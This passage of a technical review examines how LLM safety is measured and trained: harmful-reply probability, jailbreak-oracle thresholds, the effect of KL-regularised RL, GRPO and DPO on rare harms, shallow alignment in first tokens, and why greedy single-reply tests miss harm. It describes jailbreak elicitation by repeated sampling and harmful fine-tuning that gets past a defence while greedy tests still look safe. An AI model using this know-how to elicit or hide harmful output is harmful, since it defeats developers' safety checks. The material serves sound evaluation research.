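Under either formula, a tester cannot simply measure the harmful probability of a single message and multiply it by the number of turns. Li and colleagues prove this with a construction in which the attacker's first message is longer than any prompt in the training data, so no stage of the conversation matches a training prompt. Two models can behave identically on every training prompt, yet one can be harmful at all *T* turns of this conversation and the other at none. The example is artificial, but in practice each *p*ₜ has to be measured in conversations like those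 the model will actually have.

### Severity and averages

Harmful probability measures how often a model gives harmful replies, but not how severe they are. Expected severity multiplies how often harm occurs by how bad it is, so two models can have the same expected severity but different harmful probabilities. Suppose one model gives a harmful reply once in 100 draws, with a severity of 10 out of 100, and another gives one once in 1,000 draws, with a severity of 100. Both have an expected severity of 0.1, but the first has ten times the harmful probability. If the judge only counted replies with a severity of at least 50 as harmful, the first model's harmful probability would be zero.

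*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, grades each compliant reply on four scales from 0 to 25. It separately reports the severity of compliant replies, the rate of non-compliance and the expected harm, to which refusals and empty replies contribute zero. Yuan and colleagues also measured both the number and severity of a model's failures, and found that OpenAI's safe-completion training made the failures milder. Their severity scale includes the likelihood that a reply, once written, leads to real-world harm. This likelihood differs from the probability that the model writes the reply.

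Averages over prompts cause more confusion, because researchers often report them as "the harmful rate". Dutt and colleagues, for instance, define their rate by drawing both a prompt and a reply at random. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), the model is deterministic, so each prompt's harmful probability is 0 or 1. The *p* in that paper's statistics is the chance that a new prompt succeeds, and only the choice of prompt is random.

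Jones and colleagues define three measures that can distinguish models with the same average harmful probability. Worst-query risk is the highest harmful probability among the prompts. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose harmful probability exceeds a chosen level. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each prompt once, or 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). For example, a model with a harmful probability of 50% on one prompt and one in a million on 999 others has about the same average as a model with about 0.05% on all 1,000, but the first model's worst-query risk is 50% and the second's is about 0.05%.

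| Measure | Risk in one prompt | Risk spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful probability | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Worst-query risk | 50% | 0.05% |
| Behaviour frequency (above 10%) | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aggregate risk | 50% | 39% |

The average is enough to calculate the expected number of harmful replies, which is about 0.5 for both models. It does not show that a developer could remove nearly all of the first model's risk by fixing one prompt, or that the second model has no such prompt.

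The average also depends on which prompts the tester includes. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) uses prompts that annotators wrote to cover four categories of harm at four levels of severity, and it warns that they do not estimate how common harm is in natural traffic. Multiplying an average from such prompts by a company's daily traffic would not give a meaningful estimate of expected harms.

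### One sufficiently likely harmful reply

Lin and colleagues instead ask whether a model, given a prompt and decoding settings, has at least one reply that a judge rates harmful and whose probability reaches a threshold. They call this the jailbreak oracle problem. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to produce what its safety training should prevent. Finding such a reply proves that the harmful probability is at least as high as that reply's probability. If no such reply exists, that doesn't usefully limit the harmful probability, because the probabilities of many harmful replies below the threshold can add up.

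Suppose a model refuses a request 70% of the time with a single 12-token sentence. The other 30% of the probability is spread evenly over a billion harmful 200-token replies, each with a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Under a fixed threshold of one in a million, every harmful reply counts as negligible, so the model passes even though 30% of its samples are harmful.

Lin and colleagues reject fixed thresholds because the probability of a reply shrinks exponentially with its length. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a threshold of one in a million excludes every reply longer than 131 tokens. Lowering the threshold enough to admit long replies would admit very improbable short ones. Their threshold therefore changes with the length *n* of the reply:

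τ(*n*) = ε × ℓₙ

Here ℓₙ is the probability of the first *n* tokens of a reply, averaged over sampled replies at least *n* tokens long. The tester chooses ε, which sets how improbable a harmful reply can be, compared with a typical reply of the same length, and still count. If ε = 1, the harmful reply must be at least as probable as the average, while ε = 10⁻⁴ allows it to be up to 10,000 times less probable.

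In the hard case, only the harmful replies reach 200 tokens, so ℓ₂₀₀ is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the threshold is 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Every harmful reply has a probability well above that, so the answer changes to yes.

However, the correction depends on the refusal being short. Suppose the model's single refusal is also 200 tokens long and the harmful probability is still 30%. The average now includes the refusal and becomes 0.7 × 0.7 plus a tiny contribution from the harmful replies, or about 0.49. The threshold rises to 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, far above the probability of any harmful reply, so the answer is again no.

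In their experiments, Lin and colleagues avoid much of this problem by estimating ℓₙ from harmless prompts, where a long stock refusal is unlikely to dominate the estimate. If typical 200-token answers to those prompts have an average probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the threshold is 10⁻¹⁴ and the test returns yes for both versions of the hard case. But their formal definition requires the threshold to come from the prompt under test, and this threshold comes from other prompts.

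The choice of ε also affects the results. Lin and colleagues searched for harmful replies by Llama 3.1 8B to 128 harmful requests, with a limit of ten minutes per request. They found a qualifying reply for 12.5% of the requests with ε = 1, for 24.2% with ε = 10⁻⁴ and for 31.3% with ε = 10⁻⁸. They say the middle setting corresponds to jailbreaks that may appear once in every 10,000 generations, but ε is a ratio between two probabilities and does not give a frequency. If typical replies have a probability of 0.9 per token, a 200-token reply at the 10⁻⁴ threshold has a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ and would appear about once in 14 trillion draws.

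## What common training objectives do to harmful probability

Training largely determines a model's harmful probability. Each stage has an objective, a number that training minimizes or maximizes by adjusting the model. The usual objectives depend on the probabilities of many replies and don't single out the most likely one, so their form fits the distributional view better than the modal view. But how strongly they lower a harmful reply's probability depends on how probable that reply still is.

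### Supervised fine-tuning on refusals

For supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful prompts with example refusals. The objective is the cross-entropy loss, which for a prompt *x* and an example reply *y* is

loss = −ln *p*(*y* | *x*)

Training lowers the average of this loss over the examples. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this as matching one distribution to another. The average loss is lowest when the model gives each reply a probability equal to its share of the examples for that prompt. If three quarters of the examples for a prompt use one refusal and a quarter use another, the best-fitting model samples them three to one. If all the examples are refusals, a model that fits them perfectly has a harmful probability of zero.

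However, the loss has no term for harmful replies. They become less likely only because probabilities add up to 1, so making the examples more likely leaves less probability for other replies. If a model moves 1% of its probability from a fraudulent email to a polite refusal that is not among the examples, its loss does not change.

Training also suppresses a harmful reply more weakly as the reply becomes rarer. Each step raises the score of the training example's next token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. If the example starts with "Sorry", the score of "Sure" falls 500 times as fast when "Sure" has a probability of 5% as when it has 0.01%.

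Suppose the training examples for a prompt use ten different refusals equally often. Even a perfect model has an average loss of ln 10, or 2.3026, because it cannot predict which refusal an example will use. A model that gives harmful replies with a probability of one in a thousand and splits the rest equally among the ten refusals has a loss of 2.3036. Making its harmful replies a thousand times rarer would lower the loss by only 0.001.

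A model trained to match a distribution also learns its faults. If 1% of the example replies are harmful, the best-fitting model is harmful 1% of the time, even though its greedy reply may be a refusal. Safety data can contain a much higher share of harmful replies. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of paired replies, the "preferred" label only means that a reply was the safer of the two. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, checked the dataset with GPT-4o-mini and found that 82.2% of the preferred replies were unsafe.

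### Reward training and collapse

In reinforcement learning, the grade for each reply is a number called the reward. It may come from a judge or from a reward model, a network that developers train on pairs of replies to predict which one people would prefer. In the pairs that *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes, the preferred reply to a harmful prompt is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. For a harmless prompt, the rejected reply is an unnecessary refusal.

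The simplest objective is the average reward of replies sampled from the model. Suppose every harmless reply earns the same reward and every harmful reply earns Δ less. If *H* is the harmful probability, then

average reward = reward of a harmless reply − Δ × *H*

When every harmful reply gets the same penalty, the average reward depends on the total probability of harmful replies, whether that probability comes from one likely reply or a million unlikely ones. If the penalty grows with severity, as in the safe-completion training of Yuan and colleagues, the average reward depends on the expected severity of the harm instead.

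The formula also implies that removing rare harm raises the average reward very little. With Δ = 1, cutting *H* from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ raises it by about 0.0001. Training usually includes harmless requests too, and changes in how the model handles those can be much larger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training that mixes harmful and harmless tasks. Compared with the fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later training stage then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%.

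Korbak and colleagues object to plain reward training because it leads to collapse. If one reply has the highest reward, the best model under this objective always gives that reply, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. On a harmful prompt, the model might repeat one refusal word for word. The modal and distributional views would then agree, because the model would have only one possible reply. In practice, training only approaches this state. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, for a simple model that chooses among several good options and a bad one, that the probability of the bad option approaches zero only as training continues indefinitely.

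### The KL penalty and the odds of harm

To prevent collapse, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which this stage of training starts. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. If *p* is the trained model and *p*₀ the reference model, the objective is

average reward − β × KL(*p*, *p*₀)

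Here KL(*p*, *p*₀) is the average of ln(*p*(*y* | *x*)/*p*₀(*y* | *x*)) over replies sampled from the trained model. The number β sets how much the reward must rise to offset a given departure from the reference model.

The best possible model under this objective has an exact formula, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of it. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the objective. The quantity *r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln(*p*(*y* | *x*)/*p*₀(*y* | *x*)), where *r* is the reward, must therefore be the same for every reply. Solving for *p* gives

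*p*\*(*y* | *x*) = *p*₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Now suppose again that harmful replies earn Δ less than harmless ones. Adding up the formula over all harmful replies gives their total probability, and adding it up over all harmless replies gives theirs. Dividing the first total by the second cancels *Z* and leaves the odds of harm:

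*H*/(1 − *H*) = *H*₀/(1 − *H*₀) × exp(−Δ/β)

If the reference model's harmful probability is *H*₀, training to the optimum multiplies its odds of harm, *H*₀/(1 − *H*₀), by exp(−Δ/β), whatever the value of *H*₀. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the equivalent result for correct and incorrect answers, and shows that the proportions within each class stay unchanged from the reference model. The most likely harmful reply before training would therefore remain the most likely harmful reply afterwards.

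| Δ/β | Harmful probability if the reference has 50% | If the reference has 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.37% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20.7 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Once harm is rare, each further tenfold reduction requires Δ/β to rise by only about 2.3. Common settings fall far outside the table's range. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers commonly use β = 0.001. With a reward gap of 1, the harmful probability at the optimum would be about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

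The same arithmetic qualifies Korbak and colleagues' claim that the penalty prevents collapse. At β = 0.001, if two replies start out equally likely and one has a reward just 0.1 higher, that reply becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that with a weak penalty the optimum is often concentrated on very few replies, so collapse can be the correct solution to the objective.

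The direction of the penalty is one of two details that can keep the harmful probability much higher. KL(*p*₀, *p*) averages over the reference model's replies instead of the trained model's, and it grows without limit as the trained model's probability of any reply that the reference model can give approaches zero. With this version, a reward gap of 1 and a reference probability of 50%, the formula in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* gives an optimal harmful probability of 4.8% at β = 0.1 and 0.05% at β = 0.001. Developers may use this version without meaning to, since GX-Chen and colleagues cite evidence that GRPO, a popular algorithm, estimates it.

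The judge's errors also limit how far training can reduce harmful probability. If the judge always classifies a certain kind of harmful reply as harmless, that kind gets the same reward as harmless replies, and training does not suppress it. Suppose the reference model's replies are harmful half the time and the judge misses 1% of the harmful ones. Even with a very small β, the optimum then has a harmful probability of about 1%.

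Even with a perfect judge, the KL-regularised optimum never gives a harmful reply zero probability. Korbak and colleagues describe a different target for outputs a model must never produce, such as curse words. It sets the probability of every banned reply to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. They note that a language model may be unable to represent this target exactly.

### Why the signal fades

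The formula for the optimum does not say how long training takes to get there. Reinforcement learning algorithms sample replies from the current model and shift probability towards those with better rewards, so they directly penalise a harmful reply only when they sample one. At a harmful probability of 10⁻⁴, the chance that a batch of 1,000 sampled replies contains no harmful one is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

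Nine times out of ten, the batch looks exactly like one from a model that is never harmful.

The problem is worse for algorithms that compare replies to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a small group of replies to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards vary. The result, called the advantage, determines how far training raises or lowers the reply's probability. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance of this for a group of *G* replies with two possible rewards, which is *H*ᴳ + (1 − *H*)ᴳ when written in terms of the harmful probability *H*.

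| Harmful probability | Groups of 8 with no signal | Batches of 1,000 with no harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 10% | 43% | almost none |
| 1% | 92% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.92% | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 99.9992% | 99.9% |

A harmful reply has a strong effect on training when it is sampled. In a group of eight replies with one harmful, the harmful reply's advantage is −2.65, while each of the others has an advantage of +0.38. But when the probability of a harmful reply is 10⁻⁴, only about one group in 1,250 contains one.

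When all the replies to a prompt earn the same reward, the KL penalty may be the only thing that changes the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows this on 190 maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. In safety training, that penalty pulls the model back towards a reference model that may be harmful more often. Many developers also skip prompts whose replies all earn the same reward to save computing time, which would exclude most prompts that rarely lead to harmful replies.

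Larger batches would help only partly, because the signal is weak even when training uses the exact average over all possible replies. Suppose training adjusts only the logarithm of the odds of harm. For small adjustments, the average reward changes by Δ × *H*(1 − *H*) per unit change in this quantity. That rate is 0.25Δ when *H* is one half but only about 0.0001Δ when *H* is 10⁻⁴, about 2,500 times smaller. At a fixed learning rate, going from one harmful reply in 100 to one in 1,000 takes about ten times as many steps as going from one in ten to one in 100. At the optimum, however, the two reductions require nearly the same increase in Δ/β.

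Similar limits hold for real models, which have billions of parameters. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the size of a prompt's average gradient is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) derives a bound for GRPO that is proportional to the standard deviation of rewards within the group. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(*H*(1 − *H*)), which is 0.5 when the harmful probability *H* is one half and about 0.01 when it is 10⁻⁴. Razin and colleagues add that rescaling each batch's update, as some optimisers do, does not solve the problem, because prompts with varied rewards still dominate the batch.

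Razin and colleagues were mainly concerned with the opposite case, in which a model nearly always gives bad replies and so rarely produces a good one to reinforce. They found many such prompts in three of seven datasets with two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Supervised fine-tuning helps there because it changes the model strongly when the example reply is improbable. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. But both methods have only a weak effect on a model that is already safe nearly all the time.

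### Training on pairs of replies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a form of preference training that needs no reward model. Its loss depends on how much more likely the preferred reply is than the rejected one, compared with the same ratio in the reference model, so the total probability of harmful replies is free to rise or fall. Suppose the reference model gives a refusal a probability of 0.2 and a certain fraudulent email 0.001, and training lowers these to 0.02 and 0.000001. The ratio rises from 200 to 20,000, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49. But the total probability of all other replies rises from 0.80 to 0.98, and the loss on this pair is the same whether those replies are refusals or other fraudulent emails. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that if the reference model favoured the rejected reply strongly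 enough, the loss can fall even while the trained model still gives that reply a higher probability than the preferred one. They also cite earlier work showing that DPO often leaves even the preferred replies with almost no probability.

### Changes in the first few tokens

The weak signal from rare replies also affects which parts of a reply change most during training. In 2024, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They measured the KL divergence between each pair's predictions for every token of harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, which means safety training had mostly changed how replies begin.

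A refusing opening can be enough to make most replies harmless. Without one, the Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. Starting each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rates to 2.1% and 1.0%, although neither model had any safety training. Text that starts by declining usually goes on declining, and the models had learned this in pretraining.

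Qi and colleagues offer an explanation for each training method. The example replies in supervised fine-tuning rarely begin with harmful text and then turn into a refusal, because people don't naturally write that way. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to stop after one.

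Later work found the same pattern in newer models. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured a divergence for Llama-3.1-8B of about 1.8 early in the reply and 0.5 later. *A2D* (2025) reports a similar decline in diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a reply in any order. In these models, the divergence was highest in the first steps of generation.

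Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the pattern to the base model's confidence. Once a refusal has started, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so fine-tuning and DPO have little left to correct. They prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, each unit of training can change its predictions by at most a constant times √(2ε). In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At that level, √(2ε) is about 1, so the bound doesn't imply any slowdown. The measured trend fits their explanation, but the theorem supports it only in an idealised case.

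Some newer training methods do not produce this pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports high divergence throughout the reply on harmful prompts but low divergence on ordinary ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model learns to write an assessment of the request before deciding how to answer. The divergence is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Kumar and colleagues also report safety effects beyond the first few tokens in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, after changing the order of DPO training data and updating the reference model between stages.

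If training changes only the opening, it can lower the harmful probability only by making the openings that lead to harmful replies rarer. Suppose a safety-trained model opens its reply with "Sure" once in 1,000 draws, and 80% of the continuations are harmful, as in the reference model. This opening alone contributes 0.0008 to the harmful probability. To reduce that to one in a million, training would have to make "Sure" 800 times rarer on every harmful prompt.

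The KL-regularised optimum would be much safer after an opening such as "Sure". Its formula applies to complete replies, so the factor exp(−Δ/β) multiplies the odds of harm after any opening, just as it does at the start. With Δ/β = 10, odds of harm of four to one after "Sure" would fall to about one in 5,500. If "Sure" were still drawn once in 1,000 times, it would add only 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ to the total probability of harm. A model whose later tokens have barely changed is therefore far from this optimum. Replies that open with "Sure" have little influence on training because they make up only a thousandth of the samples.

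Training can reduce harm that is too rare to appear in the samples, because the same parameters produce the replies to every prompt, and a penalty on one prompt can change the replies to others. This may account for much of models' safety on prompts outside their training data. But the training objective barely measures this reduction. Suppose a training run draws 1,000 replies to a prompt in total. If the probability of a harmful reply is one in a million, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them is harmful, and the rewards would then be the same as for a model that is never harmful on that prompt. Common training objectives depend on the whole output distribution, but rare harm has little effect on them, so some researchers design objectives specifically for rare harms.

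## What one greedy reply per prompt shows and misses

Training can leave some harmful replies so rare that none appear in a sample. The usual safety test is even less likely to find them, because testers typically take one reply to each harmful prompt, often the greedy one, and count how many the judge labels harmful. A few studies have instead drawn between 20 and 10,000 replies to each prompt.

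### How many replies testers draw

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* describes greedy decoding as the dominant setup in research on whether models stay safe when users try to make them misbehave. Larsen adds that testers who use AdvBench and HarmBench, two popular collections of harmful requests, typically run each request once. They fix the temperature and the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

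Tests for unnecessary refusals often also use one greedy reply per prompt. For example, *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) tests each setting of its model on 250 harmless prompts from the XSTest benchmark and 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, with replies limited to 128 tokens.

Other testers use sampling or draw a few more replies. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares 18 models on 141 prompts about biological research at a temperature of 0.7. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes common practice as one or a few replies per prompt at cautious settings. It imitates this with three replies at temperature 0, where the extra two should add little. Angell and colleagues list several studies of misaligned behaviour that draw hundreds of replies per prompt, but note that tests of jailbreaks often draw only one. Extra replies help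 most if the tester reports results for each prompt, because an average such as Anthropic's harmless response rate doesn't show which prompts fail or how often.

Sampling one reply per prompt can estimate how often a model gives harmful replies on average, but taking one greedy reply per prompt can't. Suppose a test has 100 harmful prompts, and on each of them the model refuses under greedy decoding but gives a harmful reply in 10% of samples. Greedy decoding produces no harmful replies, however often the tester repeats the test. Sampling one reply per prompt produces ten on average, which matches the true rate of 10%.

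When harm is rare, both kinds of test usually find nothing. If a model had a 0.1% chance of replying harmfully to each of 313 requests, a test with one sampled reply per request would find no harmful reply in 73% of runs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which draws 100 replies for every combination of model, prompt and temperature, concludes that tests with three or fewer replies systematically underestimate the risk. Small samples at the right settings aren't statistically biased, because their failure rate is correct on average over many runs. But most of those runs contain no failures, so a tester who runs the test once will usually conclude that the model is safer than it is.

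### Why testers use greedy decoding

In the example with 100 prompts, the number of harmful sampled replies varies between runs, typically from 7 to 13. A developer comparing two equally safe versions of a model could easily count 7 for one and 13 for the other. Greedy decoding removes this noise, but the result still depends on which prompts are chosen. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* calculates that if a deterministic model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on new prompts of the same kind runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

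Greedy tests also take much less computation. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 requests, so they generated and judged 3.13 million replies per model, while a greedy test needs only 313. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives cost as the main reason most evaluations of language models use a single output per example.

Repeating a greedy test should give the same replies, but whether it does depends on the hardware and software. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts five times each at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text every time for 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The text probably varied because of tiny rounding differences that arise when graphics processors handle many prompts together. Most of the changes in wording made no difference to safety, but the judge's label still changed between runs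 on 5.1% of the prompts for Llama and 9.2% for Qwen 2.5. Some of these label changes happened because the judge gave different labels to identical replies.

A greedy test may also be enough to rank models. Song and colleagues compared greedy scores with the average score of 16 to 128 sampled outputs on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. They measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, and found values from 0.71 to 0.92. If there are no ties, 86% to 96% of model pairs kept their order.

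However, the scores themselves could differ a lot. Llama-3-8B solved 58.5% of the programming problems in HumanEval with greedy decoding, but an average of 31.8% with sampling at temperature 1. These benchmarks measure ability, so they give only indirect evidence about safety tests.

### Ten thousand replies to the same request

Angell and colleagues made the comparison for safety, sampling at temperature 1. They used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests with its own judge model. The gap between one greedy reply and 10,000 sampled replies, mentioned earlier for two of their models, appeared in all five.

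| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy test understates how many requests can lead to harm. Llama-3.1-8B failed it on five requests, but about 232 requests produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000. The test also understates how much models differ. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 were two requests apart on the greedy test, a gap that could easily be due to the choice of requests. With 10,000 replies per request, they were about 147 requests apart.

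The greedy test ranked the models correctly, apart from the tie between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Angell and colleagues stress that the ranking can change with the number of samples, but they report only one such change. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. This can happen when one model gives harmful replies fairly often to a few requests, while the other gives them rarely but to many requests.

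The right-hand column of the table roughly counts the requests whose probability of a harmful reply is above about one in 10,000, the level at which 10,000 replies have a 63% chance of including a harmful one. It doesn't measure that probability, so a request that gets a harmful reply half the time counts the same as one that gets a single harmful reply in the whole experiment. Telling them apart requires estimating the probability for each request, and Angell and colleagues developed a way to do this with less computation.

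### Identical greedy results from different models

Two models can have the same greedy score and still behave differently when sampled. Scholten and colleagues found examples in unlearning, training meant to make a model forget specific information. One of their tests used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question.

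Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten everything. Scholten and colleagues then sampled answers to each question and calculated an upper limit on the probability of a leak, with 99% confidence. The limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. They normally drew 1,024 answers per question. With that many answers, a limit above 10% requires about 80 leaks, and a question with no leaks would have a limit of 0.45%.

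They also tested several unlearning methods on Phi-1.5, a small model that had learned facts about invented authors. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely its wording matched the true answer. On a single question, pairs of methods had identical greedy scores, but the scores of 1,024 sampled answers were distributed very differently.

For two of the methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference, the greedy score matched the average score of the sampled answers, at 0.32 and 0.33 respectively. So greedy decoding doesn't always give too favourable a picture. But the sampled scores varied considerably, which matters when the information is a password or a medical record. An average of 0.32 could come from answers that all share a few words with the truth, or from a model that reveals the whole truth in 32% of its answers.

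In a safety test from the same study, Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and a classifier estimated the probability that each reply was harmful. For the request that Scholten and colleagues examined in detail, every model's average score over 1,024 sampled replies was higher than the score of its greedy reply. Greedy decoding also understated the risk across the full set of requests. The study used top-p sampling with *p* = 0.9, so the harmful replies did not depend on extremely improbable words. The models have at most about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the gap may differ in size for current models.

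*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* (ICML 2026) describes Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, in which someone trains a safe model on harmful examples to remove its refusals. Developers apply Booster during safety training, before any attack. After an attack, the protected model still looks safe under greedy decoding but often fails when sampled, because the attack moves probability from refusing tokens to complying ones without changing which token is most likely.

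Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" with probability 0.80, "I" with 0.15 and "Sure" with 0.05. If an attack changes these to 0.50, 0.15 and 0.35, the greedy opening is still "Sorry", but the model now opens with "Sure" in more than a third of sampled replies. A developer who ran greedy tests before and after the attack could see the same result and conclude that the defence had worked. This is worse than understating one model's risk, because developers use such comparisons to choose between defences.

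### Labels that change between runs

Larsen measured how often a judge model's label for a prompt changes from one reply to another. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, the label changed at least once on 18.4% of the prompts for Gemma 3 12B, 26.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 27.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 27.7% for Qwen 3 8B.

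Many of these changes are minor. A prompt counts as changed even if 19 replies refuse and one gives limited information with warnings. The label changed on about 25% of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, but the models fully complied at least once on only 13%. So in at least about half of the cases where the label changed, no reply fully complied.

The changes were also concentrated on requests where people might disagree about the harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by topic and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

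For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of all 20 replies 92.5% of the time. This gives some support to the modal view, since one reply usually shows the model's most common behavior. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1, but each figure appears to compare replies at the same temperature. If so, the 98.7% measures how often greedy replies agree with one another, not how well they predict sampled replies.

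Whether a single reply matches the majority label matters less on the distributional view, because a model that replies harmfully 1% of the time on every prompt still matches its majority label 99% of the time. Larsen recommends at least three replies per prompt, which is reasonable for finding the majority label but not for finding rare harm. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, the chance of seeing a harmful reply is 0.3% in a sample of three and 2% in a sample of 20.

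The study also contains evidence that greedy tests can overstate harm. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of replies, so a greedy test of these models would have shown slightly higher average compliance than a test at that temperature. Larsen suggests that some replies at temperature 1 may have been too incoherent to help with the request.

When the models complied with a prompt at all, they often did so repeatedly. For the 454 combinations of model and prompt with at least one compliant reply, Larsen estimated that a user would need a median of two tries to get such a reply. This implies that in about half of these combinations, the model complied in at least half of its replies. A greedy test would probably catch many of these cases.

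A single reply per prompt can give a fair estimate of a model's average rate of harmful replies but still be a poor guide to any particular prompt. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) collected about 322,000 replies from nine models at six temperatures from 0 to 1. For vulnerable models, the rate of changed decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where the average rate of harmful replies changed only modestly. Some prompts that got a safe reply in one run got an unsafe one in another, and others did the reverse.

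Greedy decoding seems to be more reliable for prompts that a model answers without refusing. Howard and colleagues took prompts with a harmless greedy answer, sampled new replies at a temperature of 2, and concluded that the risk of a harmful reply was still low. This is reassuring for ordinary questions, but most safety tests consist of requests that a safe model should refuse.

### When the judge raises false alarms

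Drawing more replies gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, which is a particular problem when a test counts a prompt as unsafe if the judge flags any reply. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply to a prompt, but the judge wrongly flags each reply with probability *f*. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm follows the same formula as the chance of at least one harmful reply, with *f* in place of *p*.

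| False alarms per reply | 1 reply | 100 replies | 1,000 replies | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
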